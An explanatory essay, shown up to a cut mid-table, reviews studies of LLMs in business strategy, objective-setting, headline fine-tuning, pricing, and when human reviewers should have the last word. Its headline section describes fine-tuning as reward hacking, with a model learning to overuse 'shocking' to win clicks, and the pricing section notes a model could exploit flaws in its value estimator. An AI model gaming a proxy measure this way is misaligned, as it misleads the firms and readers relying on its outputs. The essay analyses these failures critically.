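Four more help build the theory. One proposes theories, one draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, one coaches the user, and one checks the logic for gaps. For the January rack, the diagram might run from travellers who want a suit, to travellers who notice the rack, to sales at full price.

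The last four evaluate the theory. They help the user put probabilities on parts of the diagram, estimate what the theory is worth, test its assumptions and compare it with rivals. Suppose the owner sees an 80% chance that enough travellers want a suit, a 50% chance that they then notice the rack, and a 70% chance that they then pay full price. The chance that all three hold is

$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.28.$$

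That may be lower than the owner expected, since they felt fairly optimistic about each step. It can also help them decide where to start, because a sign in the window is a cheap way to test whether anyone notices.

The theory-based view grounds an LLM much more loosely than an ordering formula does. The formula calculates how many suits to buy, while the theory-based view only describes what a well-built argument looks like and contains no facts about winter travellers. An LLM can therefore follow it perfectly and still produce a well-built argument in which every causal claim is false.

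### The trial

Camuffo and colleagues tested a reduced version of Aristotle in December 2024. They describe it as three of the ten assistants, but one of the three is the orchestrator, so the version included only two of the ten, one that proposes theories and one that coaches. It did not help users state the problem, assign probabilities or run experiments.

The team recruited managers in the United States and Britain through Prolific, an online panel. It excluded 373 of the initial 1,349 for failing checks on attention, consistency or understanding. The remaining 976 had an average of four years of managerial experience.

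All participants first watched a three-minute video about the theory-based approach. They then wrote a plan of at least 250 words for a profitable tech start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years, estimated its chance of success, and rated their confidence in their theory from 1 to 7. The team randomly assigned them to revise the plan alone, with GPT-4o as an ordinary chatbot, or with the cut-down Aristotle, which also ran on GPT-4o. After revising, they gave new ratings. Both chat windows had the name "Aristotle", so expectations about the tool should not explain any difference between the two chatbot groups.

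Two experts rated all 1,952 plans, from before and after the revision, without knowing which tool, if any, each manager had used. They scored overall quality from 1 to 5 after considering novelty, feasibility, environmental impact and financial impact. The table shows how much more each measure rose for managers who used AI than for those who revised alone.

| Measure | Ordinary chatbot | Cut-down Aristotle |
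|---|---|---|
| **Quality, rated by experts (1 to 5)** | +0.255 (p = 0.006) | −0.033 (p = 0.70) |
| **Chance of success, estimated by experts** | +6.2 points (p = 0.002) | −0.9 points (p = 0.64) |
| **Chance of success, estimated by the manager** | +1.7 points (p = 0.057) | +3.3 points (p < 0.001) |
| **Manager's confidence (1 to 7)** | +0.21 (p = 0.001) | +0.23 (p < 0.001) |

The chatbot raised quality by about a quarter of a point, a modest gain but unlikely to be due to chance. Aristotle's effect on quality was close to zero. Judging by the standard errors, the gap of 0.29 between the two systems is also unlikely to be due to chance.

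Managers who used Aristotle nevertheless became more optimistic, and the experts saw no reason for it. With the chatbot, the experts' estimates rose by more than the managers' own. Nobody built the start-ups, so the trial can't show how well calibrated anyone was. But before any AI was involved, the managers had put their chances at 63% on average, which seems very high for a plan to halve restaurant waste in five years. Even those who revised alone then added another 5 points. A tool that raises such estimates further without improving the plan probably makes calibration worse.

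### Experienced managers and managers with doctorates

The averages hide some differences between groups. Camuffo and colleagues looked separately at the 184 participants with at least ten years of managerial experience and the 113 with a PhD. The changes are again relative to similar managers who revised alone.

| | Experienced, chatbot | Experienced, Aristotle | PhD, chatbot | PhD, Aristotle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
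| **Quality, rated by experts** | +0.20 (p = 0.35) | +0.42 (p = 0.046) | +0.55 (p = 0.099) | +0.16 (p = 0.50) |
| **Manager's estimate of success** | +0.8 points (p = 0.66) | +4.0 points (p = 0.067) | +4.7 points (p = 0.036) | +8.4 points (p < 0.001) |
| **Manager's confidence** | +0.23 (p = 0.097) | +0.39 (p = 0.012) | +0.12 (p = 0.51) | −0.06 (p = 0.75) |

Aristotle seems to have helped experienced managers write better plans. Camuffo and colleagues say that this happened "without confidence inflation", which is hard to reconcile with the 0.39 rise they report in these managers' confidence. They may mean that the better plans justified the rise, which would be a fair reading but is different from saying that confidence stayed level.

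Managers with PhDs raised their estimates of success by 8.4 points after using Aristotle, but their plans did not clearly improve. Their confidence in the theory behind those plans did not rise either. One possible reason is that they delegated the work to Aristotle. Among PhD holders, 64% of those using Aristotle sent it only one message, compared with 34% of those using the chatbot. Experienced managers more often asked Aristotle to assess or refine their ideas.

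These differences suggest that a structured tool works best for people who know enough to challenge its output, but I'd treat that as a hypothesis. The team examined eight outcomes for each system in each group, and with that many comparisons a few will fall below p = 0.05 by chance. The p-value for the experienced managers' improvement is only just below 0.05, and the estimate is too imprecise to show that Aristotle helped them more than the chatbot did.

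If the improvement among experienced managers is real, the rest must have done about 0.14 points worse with Aristotle than without AI, because experienced managers were about a fifth of the sample and the average effect on quality was slightly negative. This estimate is rough because the team adjusted for different background factors in each group, but a firm that gave such a tool to all its managers might harm more plans than it helped.

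### Was the test unfair to the theory?

Camuffo and colleagues deliberately made it hard for the trial to find an effect. They chose a fairly simple problem, recruited from an online panel whose members may pay less attention than executives, and removed most of the system. They reasoned that a positive result under such conditions would be worth following up.

The first two handicaps don't explain Aristotle's result well, because the chatbot had them too and still improved the plans. A harder problem might have suited Aristotle better, but the trial offers no evidence of that. The missing assistants are a better explanation, because the test version could help a manager produce a theory but had no separate step for questioning it. Multiplying out the probabilities might have brought some of those estimates of success back down.

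The managers also barely used either system. The 603 people who sent messages averaged 2.1 each, and 39% sent only one. A method that depends on several rounds of testing and revision can't do much in one exchange.

Every participant, including those who worked alone, had just learned the theory from the video. The trial therefore measures what the software adds for people who already know the basics, not whether the theory itself is useful. The managers who did best used a general chatbot after seeing the video. Perhaps the theory helps more when managers learn it themselves than when it is built into the software, or perhaps the video made no difference. A group with the chatbot but no video would have helped to separate these explanations.

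There is also some doubt about what the ratings measured. The experts judged whether a plan was novel, feasible and valuable, but not whether its causal argument held together, which is what the theory is supposed to improve. Fluent writing may also have impressed them, as it did the graders of the BCG consultants' work. The study cannot show how much of the chatbot's lead came from better writing.

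The team also had two LLMs rate every plan, and their scores often differed from the experts' scores. Cohen's kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Between experts and LLMs it was only 0.097 for exact scores and 0.227 when the team sorted plans into thirds. However, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.74 before the revision, so the raters mostly ranked plans in a similar order but used the scale differently. The LLMs also favored the chatbot. Their ratings showed a quality gain of 0.10 points for the chatbot and 0.04 for Aristotle, and only the chatbot's gain was clearly different from zero. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on the experts' scores alone, although the exact size of the gain remains uncertain.

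A larger experiment could answer some of these questions. In *A Design Centric View of AI Enhanced Decision Making*, Camuffo (2025) registered a trial with twelve groups and a target of 2,500 managers. It crosses three kinds of help (none, a general chatbot or a theory-based system) with two kinds of problem (plausible or implausible) and two kinds of answer (one theory or several). The AI model is OpenAI's o3-mini. The implausible problem is especially interesting because Felin and Holweg would expect a theory to matter most where existing evidence suggests something can't work.

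The registry dates the experiment to April 21 and 22, 2025 and marks the trial as completed, but neither its entry nor *Beyond Black Boxes* reports any results. The plan includes scoring the logic of each theory, which would fix one weakness of the first trial. However, AI agents would do the scoring, so the poor match between human and LLM scores could be a problem again.

### Deciding what the plan is for

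Before a firm can compare strategies, it has to decide what it wants from them. Value-focused thinking, a method from decision analysis, starts with objectives and then considers the options. It separates fundamental objectives, which matter for their own sake, from means objectives, which matter because they help achieve something else. The swimsuit shop may want fewer late deliveries, but mainly because they lose it customers and money. If it scores each option on late deliveries, lost customers and profit, it counts the same harm three times.

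*ChatGPT vs. Experts*, a study by Simon and Siebert in *Decision Analysis*, tested whether an LLM could write good objectives. Simon and Siebert used six published cases in which specialists had already done so, such as evacuating buildings, planning cybersecurity and choosing which drugs to develop. For each case, they gave GPT-4o Mini a simple prompt and a detailed one. The detailed prompt listed nine properties of a good set of objectives and told the model to leave out means objectives. They scored all twelve sets on those properties from 1 to 7, and researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the scores.

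Most of the objectives were fine individually, with median scores of 6.25 for being understandable and 5 for being measurable. But the sets were poor, with medians of 2.75 for completeness, 3 for avoiding redundancy and 2 for conciseness. Most sets contained 20 objectives, many of them means objectives, and some still missed important concerns. For example, the list for evacuating buildings left out the risk to rescuers.

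Including the theory in the prompt hardly helped. The detailed prompt raised only 15 of 54 scores, usually by half a point, and lowered six. The model mostly failed to follow the instruction to leave out means objectives, much as the LLM in the software-tuning tests broke rules it had generated.

Simon and Siebert then tried two further techniques on two of the cases. One added nine thinking aids from decision analysis, such as writing a wish list for an ideal option. The other had an expert point out specific faults in the first set and ask for a revision, without supplying the correction. Each technique helped only a little alone, but together they did much better.

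| Property (1 to 7) | Cybersecurity, detailed prompt | Cybersecurity, both techniques | Drug development, detailed prompt | Drug development, both techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Only essential objectives** | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| **Complete** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| **Can be judged separately** | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| **No double counting** | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| **Concise** | 2 | 4.5 | 2 | 5 |

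Both improved sets had six objectives. Most of the gain came from cutting and merging objectives, while completeness improved in one case and declined in the other. The result depended on someone who could see what was wrong with the first set, so it isn't evidence that a manager without training could get the same result by writing a better prompt.

All the scored sets came from GPT-4o Mini, a small model, and many newer models are better. Simon and Siebert report the same broad pattern with other models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but those are no longer current either. A newer model may be better at leaving out means objectives when told to. The comparison with specialists is also demanding. Ralph Keeney, who wrote the evacuation benchmark and developed much of the method, judged both AI lists for that case better than most individuals could produce, though not good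 enough for a careful decision analysis.

### A procedure for sharing the work

Simon and Siebert recommend dividing the work into four steps:

1. People list their own objectives, and then the LLM produces a separate list. People go first so that the LLM's ideas don't anchor theirs.
2. People merge the two lists, keeping what is essential and dropping duplicates.
3. The LLM rewrites individual objectives to make them clearer and easier to measure. People then fix the set as a whole by grouping similar objectives and removing overlaps.
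4. The decision makers check that the final set fits the decision, and go back a step or more if it doesn't.

Simon and Siebert demonstrate this with energy decisions in a defence department. Nine objectives from people and twelve from an LLM were merged into a list of nine, which the LLM then reworded. The analysts still had to correct much of this list. They combined keeping operations running during disruptions with protecting energy systems from attack, because both concerned the vulnerability of supply. They removed operational readiness because it was a means to mission capability, and the burden of transporting energy equipment because other objectives already covered its effects. They also rewrote two more objectives to avoid double counting. Six objectives remained, and Simon and Siebert note that senior officials might regard even reducing vulnerability as a means to something else.

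This division of labour follows from what the LLM did well and badly in their tests, and it gives the person more to do than approve a finished list. But the example is only a demonstration, with a made-up human list at the start and a hypothetical check at the end. Nobody has compared the procedure with an analyst working alone, so the study doesn't show whether it saves time or produces better objectives. Simon and Siebert expect the procedure to help with smaller personal decisions even without an analyst, because people often forget objectives that matter to them and an LLM's list can remind them.

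## Does teaching a model why something works improve its output?

Building strategy theory into a chatbot's instructions did little to improve the average manager's plan. A firm can also train the model itself on past successes and the reasons for them. In the headline study mentioned earlier, this made headlines somewhat more appealing and reduced clickbait. But the reasons came from an LLM's analysis of test results, so the study is more direct evidence for training on explicit, tested reasons than for training on textbook theory.

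### How a model learns clickbait

Many firms A/B test marketing text by showing different versions to random groups of customers and counting clicks. They can then fine-tune an LLM on the results so that it writes more like the winning versions. In *Why it Works*, Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2026) looked for a way to do this without producing clickbait. The latest version of their paper, *From What Works to Why It Works*, reports that ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. Other exaggerated language also became more common, and the vocabulary narrowed.

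This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on a measure in ways its designers didn't want. The publisher wants interesting headlines and uses clicks to measure interest. If headlines with "shocking" win slightly more often than they lose, each win trains the model to use the word more, and nothing in the data shows when it should stop. Each test compared a few headlines for one article, so the results couldn't show how readers would react to a site where almost half the headlines described something as shocking.

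The swimsuit shop's emails could have the same problem. "Last chance" may well win a test in June, but customers who see it every week will stop believing it.

### Direct preference optimisation

The team fine-tuned its models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of outputs where one did better than the other. Call the article $x$, the winning headline $y^+$ and the losing one $y^-$. The model in training gives each headline a probability $\pi_\theta$, and a frozen copy from before training gives it a probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For each pair, the method calculates a loss:

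$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

Each fraction is the factor by which a headline's likelihood has changed since training began. The bracket is positive if this factor is larger for the winner than for the loser, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the bracket increases, and training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss over all pairs.

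A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to where it started. Suppose the winner has become three times as likely relative to the loser as it was at the start. With $\beta = 1$, the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.29, leaving little more to gain from this pair. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is still 0.64, and the winner would have to become about 59,000 times as likely relative to the loser to bring it down to 0.29.

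But a higher $\beta$ limits good changes as well as bad ones, so a publisher that raises it to get rid of "shocking" also loses some of the useful things the model learned about headlines.

### Adding the reasons

To address this, the team gives the model a block of text, K, during fine-tuning. K lists tested hypotheses about why headlines attract readers, which might include that a headline should leave a gap in what the reader knows or put a protagonist at the centre of the story. The probabilities in the formula now depend on K as well as on the article: $\pi_\theta(y|x, K)$. According to the team, K limits where the model moves, while $\beta$ limits how far.

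A list of hypotheses can change the direction even though the winners and losers are the same as before, probably because a winning headline has several features at once. It may contain "shocking" and also create a knowledge gap by holding back how the story ends. Ordinary training can make that headline more likely through either feature. If K already describes the knowledge gap, the model can make the headline more likely by following K more closely, so training reinforces the word "shocking" less. This is only a tendency, because K doesn't forbid the word.

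### Where the reasons come from

The headlines come from Upworthy, a website that ran A/B tests on its articles. According to Sudhir, the full collection has 150,817 tested versions from 32,487 tests, and the team added the text of the articles. The latest version of the paper gives results for 23,437 headlines.

The search for K starts when a reasoning LLM receives a small batch of headline pairs and suggests why the winner in each pair won. In one of Sudhir's examples, two headlines led to the same article on the death penalty. One gave the cost of an execution, $3 million, and got 19 clicks from 3,017 showings. The other called the execution of innocent people reason enough to end the practice, then added the teaser "But This?", and got 26 clicks from 2,974 showings.

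Sudhir credits the framing with a 38% higher click rate. But the difference is seven clicks, and two equally good headlines would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. An LLM that has to explain why the second headline won may therefore be explaining a chance result, and its explanation will probably sound convincing anyway.

A hypothesis such as "the winner was longer" might perfectly fit the batch of pairs that suggested it and still make headlines worse in general. The team therefore checks how each hypothesis affects the quality of generated headlines across the whole range of training data, and drops those that don't help.

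A search then looks for the best combination of the surviving hypotheses. Picking those with the highest individual scores wouldn't work as well, because hypotheses can overlap. For example, "leave a question open" and "hold back one key fact" are nearly the same advice, so the second adds little to the first. Even 20 candidates allow more than a million combinations, too many to test them all.

The team's procedure tests whether a sentence in K leads the model to write better headlines, so a false explanation can pass if it happens to steer the model well. A publisher may not care, but a manager who wants to reuse the explanation for a different audience should. To test whether a knowledge gap attracts readers, a scientist would vary the gap, hold the rest of the headline constant and watch what readers do. The ScienceBlog article *AI That Asks "Why" Writes Better Headlines Than AI That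 Just Chases Clicks* therefore slightly overstates the similarity when it compares the procedure to the way researchers build scientific understanding.

### What improved

Human evaluators preferred the knowledge-guided model's headlines 38% of the time and the standard fine-tuned model's 31.5% of the time, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). The remaining 30.5% presumably went to the original headlines by human writers, which were the third option in the earlier version of the study that ScienceBlog describes. The improvement is modest, since evaluators who chose an AI-written headline chose the knowledge-guided one about 55% of the time.

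Knowledge-guided training also had fewer side effects than standard fine-tuning. According to Sudhir, standard fine-tuning made the model overuse the five most common words and eliminated words outside the top 500, while the knowledge-guided model kept a richer vocabulary. The knowledge-guided model also used less clickbait and exaggeration, although the team had not targeted any of these faults individually. Sudhir reports better engagement scores too, in a setting where an LLM without fine-tuning scored only 12% to 25% for catchiness.

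A more direct remedy is to penalise clickbait. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) proposes using two other models to steer an LLM as it writes. One scores text for clickbait and steers the wording away from it, while the other steers the wording towards legitimate ways of attracting readers. The paper treats clickbait as the overuse of techniques that are fine in moderation, which seems right. But a penalty covers only faults that someone has defined, so a model that can no longer use "shocking" may overuse a milder word instead. Wang and colleagues also tried penalising clickbait directly, and it did not improve all their measures at once.

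K's advantage was largest when training data was scarce. Sudhir reports much higher engagement with just a quarter of the A/B tests, which makes sense if a model given a written principle doesn't have to infer it from many examples. But a quarter of this collection is still thousands of headlines. The swimsuit shop might test 20 subject lines a year, and the study doesn't show that 20 tests are enough to find reliable reasons.

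### Tested reasons and textbook theory

Sudhir suggests that firms without A/B tests take the knowledge from journals or from managers' experience. The team's own comparisons are less encouraging. It tried human expertise, an LLM's general knowledge and four other automatic methods of generating hypotheses as alternatives to its K, and none of them improved every measure. Human expertise may still have done some good, since an alternative could miss that standard by falling short on a single measure. But the best result came from reasons the team extracted from the same kind of data it was training on.

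There is also evidence that established advice on headlines can be wrong. *The Language That Drives Engagement*, a large analysis of headline experiments, found that the features highlighted by earlier research and industry advice affected how well headlines performed, but not always in the direction predicted. If a firm copied such advice into K without testing it, K might steer the model toward features that hurt performance.

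K is therefore a borderline case of domain-knowledge-in-the-loop design. It is explicit and shapes the model's output, but it is not established knowledge of the field. A cautious publisher could bring K closer to established knowledge by adding textbook principles to the LLM's list of candidates and testing them the same way.

Because K is ordinary text, an editor can also read it before training and remove any hypothesis that would embarrass the publication. Nobody can do this with a preference for "shocking" that is spread across a model's billions of parameters.

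### What LLMs already know about marketing

Ideas like the knowledge gap are usually already in an LLM's training data. Burke, Matthe and Leykin (2025), in *Assessing Artificial Marketing Intelligence*, tested models on 32,990 multiple-choice and true-or-false questions from the teaching materials of 25 marketing textbooks. As of spring 2026, models from the major providers answered about 84% to 94% correctly, up from 72.6% for GPT-3.5 in 2023. In a comparison with more than 300 people, undergraduates scored 55%, MBA professionals 61% and doctoral students 63%.

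Memorised answers don't seem to explain these scores. Rewording the questions or changing the order of the answers lowered accuracy by only 2% to 5%, and the results held for textbooks whose answers showed no sign of memorisation.

The models were nearly perfect at recalling and understanding concepts, and moderately worse at applying them, analysing a case or evaluating an argument. Newer models, especially those trained to reason at length, have closed much of that gap. People with more marketing education, by contrast, did relatively better on the harder questions than on recall, so an experienced marketer may still add something where the model is weakest.

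Applying a concept in an exam is easier than applying it at work, because the exam question supplies the relevant facts and one of the listed answers is correct. A headline writer has to decide which of many known principles matter for a particular article and its readers. In the headline study, fine-tuning led the model to overuse the word "shocking", despite whatever it had learned about marketing.

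Burke and colleagues make a distinction that helps explain this. Foundational knowledge covers how and why marketing works in general, while marketplace knowledge covers a particular firm's customers and competitors. K is written like foundational knowledge, as a list of reasons, but the team selected those reasons by what worked in Upworthy's tests, and an LLM can't get that selection from textbooks.

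### Guidance for weaker models

Written reasons might also let a firm use a cheaper model. Sudhir says that in companion work, theory-based guidance raised chatbots built on weaker LLMs to the level of the leading ones. That work appears to be Wang and Sudhir's *Beyond Mimicry to Contextual Guidance* (2024), which addresses the problem that the most capable models are expensive and hard to control at scale. Firms usually respond by training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's replies. Wang and Sudhir instead propose giving the weaker model strategic guidance in words during the conversation.

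The difference matters when a customer says something new. A chatbot that has learned to copy good replies about split seams has nothing to copy when a customer complains that the dye ran, but guidance such as "acknowledge the fault before explaining the policy" still applies. As in the headline study, though, the guidance seems to come from an LLM, here a stronger one acting as a coach, and "theory" is a loose term for it.

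A separate negotiation test gives some support to the idea, but less to the claim that weaker models catch up. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model negotiate a job offer in which both sides could gain by trading one term for another, such as salary for a later start. They measured the joint value of the deals on a normalised scale, on which pairs of business-school students averaged 0.874. They then added software, based on a theory of how people cooperate, that tracked what the other side seemed to want and planned each round.

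With this help, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 0.754 to 0.860 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.800 to 0.903, while GPT-5 rose only from 0.960 to 0.970. Of the six models that clearly gained, only Grok 3 reached the level GPT-5 had achieved without help. The software also gave each model extra planning steps, so part of the gain may have come from the planning rather than the theory. The stronger models released since would probably gain less.

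### Prices and long-term results

The effect of a price can take weeks to judge, whereas clicks arrive within hours. A deep discount raises this week's sales but may leave too little margin to promote the product later. *AIGP* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Alibaba that sets daily discounts for new products on a large shopping platform. The system combines domain knowledge with training on delayed results.

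The LLM receives a product's sales figures, a forecast of how price affects sales, customer reviews, a knowledge base and the firm's pricing rules. It reasons through these in writing and then chooses a discount. For a children's desk, it cited good reviews and the approaching school year and chose 85% of full price, while the existing system would have chosen 71%. For a three-layer steamer with hardly any sales history, it reasoned from the prices of one- and two-layer steamers.

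Training had two stages. The first taught reasoning: a large LLM wrote worked examples, another LLM discarded any that fell short of full marks for accuracy, completeness and consistency, and the team fine-tuned a smaller, cheaper model on 100,000 of the rest. The second stage trained that model on results. The team used more than five million records of past pricing decisions and their outcomes to build a separate value estimator, which predicts how a discount will affect return on investment and progress towards a 14-day sales target. The fine-tuned model proposed several discounts for each product, and the estimator ranked them. The team then used DPO to train the model on pairs of discounts that were clearly far apart, with the estimator's rankings replacing readers' clicks as the training signal.

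The team then randomly divided about 200,000 products among the systems and ran the experiment for more than 60 days. The table shows results over each product's first 14 days, relative to the existing system, which predicts sales from price.

| System | Value of sales | Return on investment | Products reaching their targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Older learning system, no LLM** | +9.04% | +3.46% | +0.88% |
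| **Small LLM, no further training** | +4.89% | +4.33% | −2.98% |
| **Large LLM, no further training** | +10.50% | +6.62% | +7.37% |
| **Small LLM, reasoning training** | +7.85% | +5.29% | +3.34% |
| **Small LLM, both kinds of training** | +13.21% | +7.59% | +8.20% |

This evidence is unusually good for the field because it comes from real sales and random assignment. Training on reasoning added about 3 percentage points to the small model's sales gain, and training on results added another 5. With both, the small model did better than one nearly eight times its size. But the team varied only the training and left the domain knowledge in place, so the results can't show how much that knowledge contributed.

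The estimator may account for much of the improvement. In a separate seven-day test without an LLM, Ma and colleagues used it to choose among discounts proposed by the older learning system. Sales were 8.3% higher than with that system's own choices, which had beaten the existing system by about 4% over seven days in the main test. Compounding the two gains gives nearly 13%, compared with 11% for the fully trained LLM over the same period. This figure is rough because it combines separate tests, and the LLM still brought more products to their targets. Even so, the comparison resembles JD.com's inventory results, where most of the improvement came from better operations research.

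However, the estimator is a poor substitute for a field test. It rated the large untrained LLM slightly below the small one (2.556 against 2.585), although the large model sold far more in practice. It gave the fully trained LLM the highest score, as expected, because DPO had trained that model to match the estimator's rankings. A firm that relied on such scores alone could set prices that exploit flaws in the estimator rather than improve sales, without noticing.

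The LLM's written explanations also warrant some caution. During the second stage, the LLM produced only discounts, and the team switched the explanations back on afterwards. Results therefore shaped the prices directly, but nobody tested the explanations against results the way Wang and colleagues tested each hypothesis in K. A manager would need the sales figures to know whether the school season justified a higher price for the desk.

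"Long-term" also means only two weeks here. If customers learn over a season to wait for the next discount, a 14-day target won't measure the harm.

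## When should a person have the last word?

If only accuracy matters, the last word should go to the person or system that fixes many wrong decisions while spoiling few right ones, and often that is the system. But the law gives people a right to human review of certain decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. Some other decisions, such as pricing, may also need a reviewer who considers more than the firm's own results.

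### When does a review help?

Suppose the swimsuit shop's AI agent decides whether to grant each late refund, and 20 in 100 of its decisions are wrong. A clerk then reviews every decision and corrects some of the wrong ones, but also overturns a few right ones, for instance by refusing a refund because a genuine photo looks suspicious.

Call the AI's error rate $e$, the share of wrong decisions that the clerk corrects $c$, and the share of right decisions that the clerk spoils $n$. The error rate after the review is

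$$e' = e(1-c) + (1-e)n.$$

The first term is the mistakes the clerk misses and the second is the mistakes the clerk adds. The review helps only if the clerk removes more mistakes than they add, so $ec$ must be larger than $(1-e)n$. Solving for $e$ gives

$$e > \frac{n}{c+n}.$$

Suppose a clerk reviews an AI's refund decisions, correcting half of the wrong ones and spoiling 5% of the right ones. If the AI gets 20 of 100 refunds wrong, the clerk fixes 10 mistakes and adds 4, which leaves 14. The clerk reduces errors only if the AI's error rate is above 0.05/0.55, or 9.1%. If a better model lowers that rate to 5%, the same clerk fixes 2.5 mistakes per 100 refunds and adds 4.75, which raises the error rate to 7.25%.

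In practice the clerk would probably get worse, because people tend to check less carefully when errors are rare. If the clerk corrected only 20% of wrong decisions and still changed 5% of right ones to wrong ones, the review would add more errors than it removed whenever fewer than 20% of the original decisions were wrong.

### Who should go last?

We can add a rule check that compares each decision with the delivery date, the photo on file and the refund formula. It corrects 40% of wrong decisions, fewer than the clerk does, but wrongly changes only 1% of right ones. The result depends on whether the clerk or the rule check reviews the decision first.

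| Order | Errors after the first review | Errors after the second review |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk, then check | 14.0% | 9.3% |
| Check, then clerk | 12.8% | 10.8% |

To see why, take any two reviewers, A and B, and apply the formula twice in each order. When we subtract one result from the other, every term containing $e$ cancels:

$$e'_{A \text{ then } B} - e'_{B \text{ then } A} = c_A n_B - c_B n_A.$$

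This is negative when $c_A/n_A$ is smaller than $c_B/n_B$, so the reviewer with the higher ratio of $c$ to $n$ should go last. The clerk's ratio is 10 and the check's is 40. Putting the check last lowers the final error rate by 1.5 percentage points, whatever the AI's error rate. Order matters because the second reviewer can correct mistakes the first one adds, but nobody corrects mistakes the second one adds.

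The figures for the clerk and the check are invented, but a more general model in *Management Science* supports the ordering rule. Zhong (2025), in *Optimal Integration*, measures a decision-maker's quality by how well they correct errors relative to the new errors they introduce, and shows that those with higher quality should come later. The last stage need not remove the most errors. In the better order above, the clerk removes 6 points and the check, which comes last, removes 4.7.

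Unlike the simple formula, Zhong's model also accounts for how hard people try. In *Optimal Integration*, people at early stages put in relatively little effort and focus on catching errors, while those at later stages work harder and focus on not adding any. For example, a shop could have a clerk quickly flag suspicious refunds and a manager take more time to settle them. Zhong also finds that generative abilities make an AI more likely to be the right choice for the last stage. Using AI there saves human work but risks hallucination, where the AI makes something up.

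*Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems* (Zanardelli, 2025) uses simulations to challenge the common assumption that adding human oversight is always the safe choice. Whether oversight is worthwhile depends on the situation and the system's design, which is consistent with the threshold above.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

A firm can have a person review only some of the AI's decisions. Suppose the AI is confident about 70 of the 100 refunds and gets 5% of those wrong, but gets 55% of the other 30 wrong. Its overall error rate is still 20%. If the clerk reviews only the doubtful 30, about 12.4 of the 100 decisions end up wrong, compared with 14 if the clerk reviews them all. Reviewing fewer cases works better here because the AI's error rate on the confident cases is below the threshold at which the clerk's review helps.

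*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, together with the AI's prediction. Nearly all of the benefit came from dividing up the cases, not from showing people the prediction. This result, like Vaccaro and colleagues' newer analysis, favours splitting the work over having a person approve everything. Splitting by confidence works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its errors.

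### Shared mistakes and unequal costs

The formula assumes that the second reviewer catches the mistakes the first one missed as often as any others, which is often untrue. Suppose the check catches only AI mistakes that the clerk would also have caught, perhaps because both rely on the same delivery date. The check then can't fix any of the 10 AI mistakes that remain after the clerk's review. Even if it fixes 40% of the 4 mistakes that the clerk added, 13.3% of decisions end up wrong instead of 9.3%. The check alone would have left 12.8% wrong, so in this case the shop would do better without the clerk.

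*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) addresses far greater dangers than business errors, but it makes the same point that checks can fail together when they share a model, a data source or a mistaken assumption. It recommends stronger authorisation for actions with greater consequences, using checks that have fewer weaknesses in common. A second LLM from the same supplier is therefore a weaker safeguard than its error rate suggests, and a manager who has read the roadworks notice may be a better check.

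The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the AI's mistakes sometimes pay out €1,200 for a €120 suit, while the clerk's mistakes only delay a legitimate refund, the clerk is worth keeping for much longer. With $w$ as the cost of a mistake the clerk could correct and $s$ as the cost of one the clerk adds, the review pays for itself in avoided mistakes when

$$e\,c\,w > (1-e)\,n\,s.$$

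If $w$ is ten times $s$, the threshold falls from 9.1% to about 1%. Costs can also change who should have the last word. If the check's rare mistakes are expensive, such as blocking every refund during a product recall, someone needs the power to overrule it.

### Measuring a reviewer

To decide when a person should have the last word, a firm needs to know how often its reviewers correct the AI's wrong answers and how often they overturn its right ones. BCG suggests comparing the share of answers that reviewers reject with the error rate the firm found in testing. If the firm expects 20% of answers to be wrong and reviewers reject only 5%, they are probably approving mistakes.

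A matching rejection rate would not prove that the review works, though. Suppose a reviewer rejected one in five refund decisions at random. The rejection rate would be the expected 20%, but the error rate would rise from 20% to 32%, because reversing a right decision makes it wrong.

A better test, which BCG also recommends, is to plant a few mistakes and tell reviewers when they miss one. This measures $c$ directly. To measure $n$, the firm has to mix in decisions it knows are right, or have someone else recheck a sample of the reviewers' changes.

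Small firms will struggle to collect enough cases. If the clerk catches 10 of 20 planted mistakes and spoils 5 of 100 right decisions, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%, and the true rate of spoiled decisions from 2% to 11%. The clerk's threshold could then be anywhere from about 3% to 28%, too wide a range for the shop to decide whether to keep the review.

The shop can improve the review even without measuring it precisely. BCG recommends that the AI present evidence for and against its answer. In BCG's example, software approves a permit application because both supporting documents are there. The reviewer should also learn that one of them may be incomplete.

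### MIT's AI Decision Matrix

Some decisions, such as mergers, have no usable error rates because a firm can't test them by planting deliberate mistakes. For these, it needs a rougher guide, such as the AI Decision Matrix in MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026). Sebastian, Weill, Haskamp and vom Brocke developed the matrix from 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies in telecommunications, finance, manufacturing and law.

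The matrix sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity depends on how clearly the data determine the answer and, according to MIT Sloan's *A framework for determining when AI can make decisions*, how much people agree on it. Risk depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do and how hard it would be to reverse. The examples in the table come from One NZ, a New Zealand telecoms company that had more than fifty AI agents in early 2026.

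| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
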